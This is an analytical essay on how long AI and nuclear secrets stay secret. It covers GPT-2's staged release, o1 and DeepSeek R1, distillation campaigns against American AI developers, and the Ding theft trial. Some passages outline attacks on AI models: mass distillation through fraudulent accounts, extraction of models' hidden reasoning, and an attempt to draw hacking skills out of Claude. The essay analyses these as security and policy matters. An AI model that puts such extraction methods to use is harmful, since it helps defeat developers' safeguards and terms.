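AI can also help people who already have laboratory skills. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes an experiment in which scientists used AI models to design entirely new viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and trained scientists still had to make and test them. The AI models therefore reduced the need for biological insight more than the need for laboratory skill. The 2026 American policy leaves this kind of computer work mostly unregulated, though it does set up a group of officials to monitor AI in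 biology.

### How biologists decide what to publish

No rule specifies exactly which results a biologist should withhold. Lewis and colleagues recommend considering the worst plausible use of a result and how much publication would contribute to it. In 2001, Australian researchers seeking a way to control mouse populations reported that an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the worst plausible use was to make a smallpox virus that could defeat the vaccine. Lewis and colleagues would demand a stronger reason to publish this result than to publish the botulinum toxin sequence, because they think the toxin is better suited to a terrorist attack than to killing people on a global scale.

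Defenders of the mousepox paper said it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough, and that it encouraged work on smallpox drugs. Another Australian group argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have done the experiment. If the group was right, the best time to weigh the risks was before the work began.

Lewis and colleagues also ask what information someone would still need to cause harm. A paper is most dangerous when it supplies the hardest part to work out, which may be a general technique rather than the result that gets alarming press coverage. The danger can also grow after publication. A virus's genetic sequence becomes more hazardous as it gets cheaper to make viruses from sequences, and nobody can withdraw the sequence once it is public. Scientists can choose a middle course between full publication and silence by checking who is asking for the details,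 or by publishing a discovery without pointing out how someone might misuse it.

RAND's working paper turns this sort of advice into a procedure. A research team answers questions about information hazards when writing its proposal, again within eight weeks of starting and no later than the midpoint, and once more at the end. If a project raises concerns, reviewers score the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales, and the two scores together place the project in one of four risk groups. Most can go ahead as planned. A riskier project might continue if the team leaves methods or data out of its publications, and in rare cases the organisation would stop the work. An independent group checks the judgments because the researchers have an interest in publishing.

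The scores are only informed guesses, and RAND wrote the procedure for its own research, not for laboratory experiments. RAND tried the questions in a tabletop exercise and on some of its own projects. Those trials are a reasonable start, but they give little indication of whether reviewers would have recognised the mousepox result as a danger before anyone infected a mouse.

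## How long AI methods stay secret: GPT-2 and the first reasoning models

The board that reviewed the bird flu papers could ask the journals to print the conclusions without the methods. In February 2019 OpenAI had a different problem with its language model GPT-2, because the methods were mostly familiar and the company was worried about the finished model. It published a paper but withheld the full model, and two master's students released a replica about six months later. In 2024 OpenAI released a new kind of model, trained to reason at length, but withheld the method. A Chinese company published its own method 130 days later, along with a model that performed about as well.

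### Why OpenAI could not edit the danger out of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue almost any opening in a similar style, but the results were erratic. OpenAI estimated that it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on popular subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. Still, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. The company released a technical paper and a version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset.

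The GPT-2 paper contained no dangerous detail that an editor could delete, like the mutations in Fouchier's paper. GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of OpenAI's previous model, with more than ten times the parameters and the data, so specialists could guess most of how it was built. Spammers and people with good uses for GPT-2 needed the same file, the trained model. Programmers were already using the smaller versions to complete code, and others used them to correct grammar or write poetry. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) doubted that anyone could remove all potential for misuse from a language model without losing some of the flexibility that makes it useful.

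A virologist can report that a virus spreads between ferrets without giving readers the virus, and health officials can still learn something from the report. But someone who wants GPT-2 to write a paragraph needs a working model. A developer can partly solve this problem by hosting the model, which lets people use it without receiving a copy, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages of increasing size. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May 2019 and one with 774 million in August. The full model followed on 5 November, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019). Meanwhile, four research organisations studied the larger models under legal agreements or through a secure interface. Solaiman and colleagues admit that each additional partner makes a leak more likely. Stability AI had a leak in 2022, when it offered its image generator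 Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

### How two students copied it

OpenAI expected others to reproduce GPT-2, but hoped that withholding the model would limit how many could do so at first and give researchers time to discuss what to do. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the work, though none had publicly released a full-size model.

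Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, was one of the people who held back. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he promised to release his own version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but he changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Szilard had failed to persuade Joliot to hold back in 1939. In both cases, publication by one group was enough to end the secrecy.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released a full-size copy of GPT-2 in late August. They and their colleagues describe the method in *OpenGPT-2*. OpenAI had said that it collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of, so the students did the same. They did not know how OpenAI had cleaned its data, so they made up their own rules. They adapted their training code from Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers had built to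 imitate fake news. Training took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. On most of their tests, the copy predicted unfamiliar text about as well as GPT-2 did.

The students argued that if two people with no experience of language modelling could do this, an overwhelming number of others could too. This is a slight overstatement, because two Brown professors joined them as authors and Google donated the computing, and a typical spammer has neither kind of help. They also depended on code published by the Grover team, which had initially restricted access to its largest model. OpenAI achieved little by withholding its training code once another group had published similar code.

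Neither side learned much about what the other was doing. The students asked the GPT-2 researchers for details of the model several times, without success. Solaiman and colleagues complained that OpenAI was largely unable to learn how replication efforts were going.

### What nine months of delay bought

Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find a software flaw often delay disclosing it by only about a month, and he criticised OpenAI for taking several months. But a short delay makes sense only when a patch is coming, and nobody was about to make the public less willing to believe what it reads. The closest equivalent to a patch was a program to detect text written by GPT-2. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of it, but the company had estimated that a practical system would need to catch 99.9 per cent or more.

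The partners' research helped OpenAI decide whether to release the full model. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full model. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the one before it, OpenAI became more willing to release it. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause.

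OpenAI also watched public forums where people discuss disinformation and abuse. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no working code, and the talk had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues blame the talk on press coverage of the original announcement. If they are right, the announcement created a small attention hazard, though the people it attracted showed little technical skill. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. The evidence is equally consistent with the delay having prevented some harm and with GPT-2 never having been much use to criminals.

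Replicating GPT-2 has become far cheaper since then. Willison (2024) linked to instructions for training the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20, though that model has only a twelfth as many parameters as the one OpenAI withheld. The Brown students' substitute for OpenAI's dataset became a common research tool and was still downloaded close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

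### What o1 did differently, and what OpenAI hid

An ordinary chatbot in 2024 began writing its answer immediately. Researchers had known for a couple of years that a model solves more problems if it first writes out its working, called a chain of thought. OpenAI trained o1 to do this well using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training program adjusts its weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. o1 learned to break problems into steps, notice mistakes and try another approach.

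OpenAI's o1 solved an average of 74 per cent of the problems on a mathematics exam for the best American high-school students, compared with 12 per cent for the company's earlier model, GPT-4o. At first, customers could use only o1-preview, a weaker early version that solved about 45 per cent.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1's results on 12 September without describing the training algorithm, the practice problems or the size of the model. OpenAI also showed customers a summary of the model's chain of thought instead of the raw text. It wanted to leave the chain of thought unedited so that staff could monitor it for signs of manipulation, but it did not want to show customers unedited text. It also cited "competitive advantage". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their own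 models on o1's reasoning.

But in the announcement, OpenAI named reinforcement learning on chains of thought as the source of the improvement. Two charts showed accuracy still rising as OpenAI used more computing for training and as the model spent longer on each problem. A competitor could learn from this which approach worked and that using more computing would probably improve results further. A company that wants to sell a new ability has to demonstrate it to customers, which reveals that it is feasible, just as the United States revealed that an atomic bomb was feasible by using one.

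### DeepSeek's published method

DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download the weights, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described how the company had trained the model.

The researchers started with the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. A mathematics problem has a known result, and a computer can run a piece of code to see if it passes a set of tests. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and the program gave each a reward, mainly for being correct. Each answer then received a score, called its advantage:

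advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training program then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones. A rare success counts for more. On a harder problem, where only one of the 16 answers is right, that answer scores about +3.9.

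DeepSeek gave the model no examples of good reasoning at this stage, but the model still began to write much longer workings, check them and start again when something went wrong. Its score on the same mathematics examination rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The output of this first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples and more rounds of training to produce R1. In the company's own tests, R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

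### Did DeepSeek find it independently?

DeepSeek published the scoring method in early 2024 as part of its research on mathematics, months before OpenAI announced o1, so it was working in this direction before it could have learned anything from o1. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote in the month R1 was released that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His statement is strong evidence because OpenAI's staff knew their own method and had no commercial reason to flatter a rival. Other groups were close as well. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced its own reasoning model, also trained with reinforcement learning, on the same day as R1.

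DeepSeek also used information that was available to everyone. It knew from the announcement that the approach worked, much as the Nth Country physicists knew that a bomb could be built. According to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that DeepSeek had new ideas and built them on other people's published work.

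A rival explanation is that DeepSeek used distillation, training its models on the outputs of OpenAI's. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of this, though Fortune (2025) notes that he gave no details. DeepSeek's paper says that the web pages used to train V3, R1-Zero's base model, included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that the company did not add them on purpose. V3 may therefore have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. But the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero needed only problems and a way to check the final answers, and OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning. DeepSeek probably worked out the training method itself, even if its base model had learned from OpenAI's.

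DeepSeek matched what o1 could do, but OpenAI has not published its method, so nobody outside the company can say how similar the two methods are. Part of OpenAI's method may still be secret.

The figure of 130 days is also inexact. OpenAI must have had the method for some time before it announced o1-preview, which would make the true interval longer. But the interval is shorter if it ends with DeepSeek's preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, or if it starts with the release of the full o1, which R1 matched, on 5 December, 46 days before R1. OpenAI has since withdrawn o1-preview from its developer service and marked o1 for retirement.

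### Months for AI, years for the bomb

GPT-2 and o1 are only two cases, but there are now broader measurements. The research group Epoch AI estimates how long the best open-weight models take to match the best models of any kind. It puts the average lag at about three months, and at about four since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, finds a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks. The nuclear intervals look like this beside them:

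| What others had to match | How long they took |
|---|---|
| The idea of a chain reaction, once fission was public (1939) | About a week |
| The plutonium route to a bomb (1940) | About two months |
| A tested atomic bomb (1945–1949) | Four years and six weeks |
| The full-size GPT-2 (2019) | About six months |
| A reasoning model, from o1-preview to R1 (2024–2025) | 130 days |
| The best models, for open-weight developers | About three months, then four |
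| The best models on hacking tasks, for open-weight developers | Four to seven months |

The first two rows suggest that AI secrets are not much harder to keep than nuclear ones, despite the gap between 130 days and four years. Good physicists rediscovered the main ideas of 1939 and 1940 at least as fast as DeepSeek reproduced o1's reasoning. The Soviet Union needed four years for its bomb because most of the building came after the idea, whereas DeepSeek had already done much of its building. It had started with a stockpile of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, and it had finished V3 by December 2024.

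### Why a lag is not a shelf life

Epoch and the AI Security Institute measure when other developers reach a level of ability, which is weak evidence of whether they have learned any particular secret. The Brown students replicated GPT-2 without ever finding out how OpenAI had cleaned its data, because their own rules worked about as well. Rivals can also know how a method works and still fall behind. *DeepSeek-R1* lists hard problems, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough computing power as requirements for its method. A company that is short of chips may understand an idea within a week but need a year to use it.

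The measured lag also depends on what companies choose to release. If DeepSeek and the other open-weight developers stopped publishing their weights, it would grow even though no laboratory had become better at keeping secrets. Measurement also normally starts when a leading company releases a model, which the company may already have been using internally for months.

Leading companies now publish less than they did, so the record from more open years may be a poor guide to how long methods stay secret now. OpenAI published a technical paper describing GPT-2. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training method and data, citing competition and safety, and the o1 announcement disclosed no more. Less publication may be one reason for the longer lag since January 2026, but the lag grew by only one month, and a shortage of chips in China could also explain it.

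The lag still matters for misuse, because a criminal can exploit a dangerous ability in an open-weight model whether or not its developer rediscovered the original method. If the lag stays at four months, a company that withholds a model's weights can expect to keep that level of ability from the public for about that long, unless the developers of the next models also withhold theirs.

### What would show that some AI secrets last

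The cases that historians can study are biased towards short-lived secrets. R1 became widely known because it succeeded. If OpenAI or Google has a training method that no outsider has thought of, outsiders cannot count it because they do not know it exists.

A lasting lead would be one sign of such a method. Suppose a company's models stay ahead at one kind of task for two years, while rivals with as much computing power know the task is possible and are trying hard to match them. The rivals would probably be missing an idea or some know-how. A shorter lead, or one over companies with far fewer chips, would not show this.

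A secret method could also show up in how much computing companies use to train their models. For example, rivals might match every new model but need three times as much computing to do it. At the recent pace of improvement, a method that saved this much would be worth about a year of ordinary progress. Companies rarely publish the figures outsiders would need to check for such a difference.

The best evidence of how long AI methods stay secret would come from later disclosure. If a laboratory published an old method along with dated internal records, researchers could check whether anyone else had described it, and when. A lawsuit might bring out similar records. A few such cases would be more informative than another year of benchmark scores, and they would include methods that nobody rediscovered.

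Secrets probably last longest when a product does not reveal them. o1's answers showed customers that long reasoning worked, but a model's answers do not show how its developer filtered the training data or kept thousands of chips running together, or which promising ideas failed at large scale. A rival has to repeat the expensive experiments to find these things out.

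## Learning a model's secrets by paying to use it

Anyone with an account can ask a commercial AI model questions and save the answers. A rival developer can then train its own model on those questions and answers, a technique called distillation. This spares the rival some of the expensive work of training a model to answer well. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission, and three American security agencies made the same accusation in September.

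### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a "teacher" model, saves the replies, and trains a "student" model to give similar replies to the same prompts. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, traces the technique to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones that cost less to run. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, the student loses very little performance.

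A company that distils its own model has an advantage over an outsider. A language model calculates a probability for every word that might come next and then picks one. Suppose the teacher has to finish the sentence "You should see a ..." and gives "doctor" a probability of 0.6 and "specialist" 0.3. The owner can train the student to match all the probabilities by minimising

−Σ p(w) log q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for each word w and q(w) is the student's. A customer usually sees only the word the teacher picked, so the sum shrinks to −log q("doctor"). The customer would have to ask many times to learn that "specialist" was half as likely.

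A developer can also use a strong model to grade the answers of the model it is training. DeepSeek's method for training R1 needed a reliable way to check answers, which is easy for mathematics but hard for essays. Anthropic believes that DeepSeek used Claude, Anthropic's model, as a grader.

A student model can pick up the teacher's tone, how it sets out an argument, and some of its skill at the tasks in the prompts. It does not receive the teacher's weights, and its developer does not learn how the teacher was trained or engineered. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, reports that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing. But it does save computing. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a Chinese team could pay for one expensive answer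 and then use it repeatedly in training. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a think-tank report, treats distillation as part of China's response to American chip controls.

### Why developers hide the reasoning

A model trained on another model's outputs can learn little from a final answer of "x = 7", but three pages of working show it which steps to try and how to recover from a mistake. OpenAI has hidden the raw reasoning of its models since o1. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) warns that extracting this reasoning can help others reproduce a model's abilities. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning for the same reason. As a result, honest customers cannot check the full working when an answer looks wrong.

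Hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it. Fortune pointed out in January 2025 that o1's visible answers, which also proceeded step by step, might be enough to help train a rival. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had already tried something similar. In a November 2024 paper, only two months after OpenAI announced o1, they described selecting about 5,000 of its answers and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve one of Alibaba's models.

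### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, it sent a House of Representatives committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. According to the memo, as quoted by The News, DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

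DeepSeek had answered the earlier suspicion about R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of its paper. In their exchange with the referees, the researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Mahmood, testifying to the House in April 2026, still described R1 as the product of a distillation attack and cited a DeepSeek paper that mentioned using external data. External data can come from many places, so that phrase does not contradict the denial. However, the denial covers only R1 and does not apply to accusations about later models.

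In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September and covered seven Chinese developers. These are Anthropic's counts where it gave one:

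| Developer | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
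| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

DeepSeek, the most famous suspect, accounted for less than one per cent of the exchanges in the February statement. Anthropic had also given a lower figure for Alibaba in a letter to American lawmakers, which Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* as 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The periods for the two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them together could count some exchanges twice.

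The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a student model gains. At 2,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's first 150,000 exchanges would total 300 million tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 50,000 times as many. But developers tend to use distilled examples late in training, when a small set can noticeably change how a model behaves, as DeepSeek's readable examples did for R1.

Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude. Over ten days, it says, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests, showed customers Claude's replies as if they came from Moonshot's Kimi model, and saved some of the exchanges for training. The relaying also exposed customers' secrets to Anthropic. One person, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, believing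 the model was Chinese. A request to DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

In its September post, OpenAI described a smaller campaign in July, aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users and linked a core group of those users to Moonshot. OpenAI did not disclose how many requests succeeded. Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

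### What outsiders have been able to check

Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. These are sensible kinds of evidence, but outsiders do not have the records to check them. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that his company had been a victim. He thought it was too early to tell, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

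Later claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are even weaker. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* traces them largely to anonymous sources and notes that no independent party has published server logs or training data to support them. Two models can also give similar answers because they learned from the same web pages.

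In July 2026, independent researchers confirmed part of this account by showing that a customer could recover hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They reported the weaknesses to the companies, and their attacks stopped working afterwards. They also noticed suspicious signs in some open-weight models, but one of the researchers, Joachim Schaeffer, stressed to The Stack that "there's no proof".

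The best public evidence that Chinese developers distil American models comes from their own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. The documents show that the practice was common and fairly open, but they do not confirm the fraudulent accounts or Anthropic's totals.

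American intelligence and police agencies have supported the companies, but some of the dates they give are puzzling. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI name six developers and call distillation the core of the developers' strategy. They say DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. All of those models except some versions of GPT-4 came out after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1, but one of the listed models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the period they give.

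It is also unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, including better engineering and model design. Anthropic argues that outsiders have mistaken abilities extracted from American models for Chinese innovation, and so have wrongly concluded that chip controls don't work. Anthropic has long supported those controls and has an interest in this explanation. It may well be right about some of recent Chinese models' skills. But DeepSeek's V3 was cheap to train largely because of its design, which DeepSeek could not have obtained by collecting a chatbot's answers.

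Large-scale distillation very probably took place, but its contribution to Chinese progress could be anywhere from modest to decisive. The Chinese developers could measure this by training two otherwise identical models, one with the distilled examples and one without, but they have little reason to publish the result.

### Threats from Washington and defences that move the problem

Distillation is not in itself illegal, and the accusations mostly concern breaches of the companies' terms of service. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, issued a memo about foreign distillation campaigns. According to ASIS International's summary, he warned that they let foreign companies sell products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The government promised to share information with American developers and explore ways to hold the foreign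 companies accountable. Uren was unimpressed by a promise merely to explore measures. He adds that in June the administration dropped a plan to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, because it did not want to escalate tensions with Beijing.

American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions that month. In November Washington announced further limits on chip sales to China, two days before a summit there.

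In the September advisory, the agencies recommended that American companies watch for suspicious use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could make stolen ones less useful for training, but an honest customer under suspicion would also get worse answers and might never find out why.

Anthropic has banned accounts, required some users to prove their identity, and strengthened the programs that look for distillation. It says early evidence suggests these measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. According to the anonymous sources in the Astra reports, the Chinese developers then turned to OpenAI because its defences were weaker. Anthropic says Zhipu similarly gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. One participant's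 restraint achieves much less if others still supply something nearly as good, as with Szilard's plan to withhold fission papers.

### Why companies keep selling access

A developer could stop distillation by outsiders if it kept a model entirely to itself. In 2026, American export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 briefly had nearly the same effect. Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they stopped practically everyone from using the models. The government lifted the controls at the end of June.

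Developers need revenue to pay for chips and research, so they want as many customers as possible. Toner describes the resulting trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The 4,000 users in the July campaign would be about one in 300,000. A detection program that wrongly flagged one honest user in 10,000 would flag about 120,000 honest people, or 30 for every suspect.

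Closing accounts is also of limited use against distillers who do not need them. Many people in China pay resellers for access to American models, and Anthropic reports that some resellers save the conversations and sell them. Anthropic also says the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts from such sellers. The resellers' customers are often students, programmers and hobbyists with no interest in distillation, and their payments keep the resellers in business.

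### What the price and the speed reveal

Selling a model gives rivals information even if they never train on its answers. They learn that a new ability is possible, as they did from o1. They also see the price, which is usually an upper limit on what the model costs to run, unless the company is selling at a loss. If the price of a given level of ability halves, rivals can infer that there is probably a cheaper way to provide it.

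Speed is a clue to the model's size. To write each token for a single user, the chips normally have to read from memory all the weights the model uses for that token, so

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the weights in use

On identical hardware, V3's maximum speed is about eleven times that of Llama 3.1 405B, because it uses 37 billion weights per token instead of 405 billion. A company cannot hide its model's speed from users, but timing the answers gives only a rough estimate of how many weights the model uses per token, because outsiders do not know how many chips the company has assigned to each request or what shortcuts its engineers have found.

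### The debris of hydrogen bomb tests

Nobody sold access to hydrogen bombs, but governments that tested them in the open air scattered evidence of how they worked. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) argue in *The H-Bomb* that this evidence included the most important secret of the design.

The early American concept that Fuchs knew about relied on heating deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. In 1950 calculations showed that the heat would escape too quickly. The following year Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller realised that a fission bomb could compress the deuterium enough to keep the reaction going. Compression also crowds the explosion's neutrons together, so nearby heavy nuclei absorb many of them and turn into isotopes that barely exist in nature. Scientists could infer from the proportions of these isotopes in the fallout that the fuel had been dense. The first American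 test of this design, on 1 November 1952, produced two new elements, einsteinium and fermium.

Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told Hirsch and Mathews that British scientists had learned about compression from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which the Americans had given them to get a second opinion. Bethe thought Soviet scientists had probably learned the same thing from the American test, because the three years between the two tests were about as long as they would have needed. But that may also have been long enough to find the idea independently. Sakharov later recalled that his colleagues had collected snow after the American test, but a chemist threw away the concentrated sample before anyone had measured it.

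Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, an engineer who advised the government, had worried before the 1952 test that it would help the Soviet Union. Governments eventually stopped most of this leak by testing underground. Teller complained that this also ended a valuable source of information about Soviet bombs. An AI company can similarly limit what leaks by letting only its own staff use a model, but then no customers pay for the model.

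### Khan and the commercial enrichment business

A business can also leak nuclear secrets. In the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco to enrich uranium in centrifuges and sell it to power companies. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor, which had him translate centrifuge documents from German. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with stolen designs, knowing which companies made the parts. Pakistan bought many of the components from European suppliers and was enriching uranium by the early 1980s. Khan's network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

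Dangerous technology has therefore leaked through commerce before. Khan got access because an international business needed subcontractors and translators, and Pakistan could buy parts because other companies wanted the orders. But Khan was an insider who took documents. Urenco's customers received enriched uranium, which a power company could have bought for decades without learning how to build a centrifuge.

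Distillation differs from studying fallout because a customer can use the ordinary product to help make a competing one, and the customer chooses what to ask for. Foreign scientists could analyze only what the last nuclear test had left in the air. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

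## Theft of AI secrets and the workforce that holds them

Khan took centrifuge designs while working for a commercial supplier, and AI companies also risk theft by their own staff. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI supercomputers. His messages and Google's activity logs became public at the trial, so outsiders can see in unusual detail how AI secrets leave a company.

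### How Ding copied Google's documents

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres where it trains its AI models. He could read internal documents on how to connect thousands of chips and divide training among them.

According to The Wire China, a business magazine that reported on the trial, he copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. He uploaded the first 129 files on 21 May 2022. That month he had also spoken to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing technology company. In June the company offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he accepted without telling Google. In 2023 he left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build supercomputers for training AI. At an investors' event in Beijing that November, he claimed on a slide that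 fewer than ten people in the world could build such a system and that he was one of them.

Google's first inquiry missed nearly all of the theft. In early December its security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, and an investigator called him on 8 December. Ding, who was in China, said he was not looking for another job. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. By then Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages. After the call he downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer, and on 26 December he resigned.

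Three days later, Google received a tip about the Beijing presentation and searched Ding's network history. According to the indictment, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024), security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

Ding was caught largely because he promoted himself on stage. Fuchs was much more careful, and British and American intelligence identified him only in 1949, from decrypted Soviet cables. An engineer who copied the same files as Ding but avoided publicity might have escaped notice, so careless thieves are probably overrepresented among the known cases.

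### The charges and the sentence

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they raised the trade secret counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires intent to benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

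Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August 2026, less than seven months after the verdict, but upheld the other seven, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that doing so would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and courted state-owned companies in late 2023, months after the uploads in the case.

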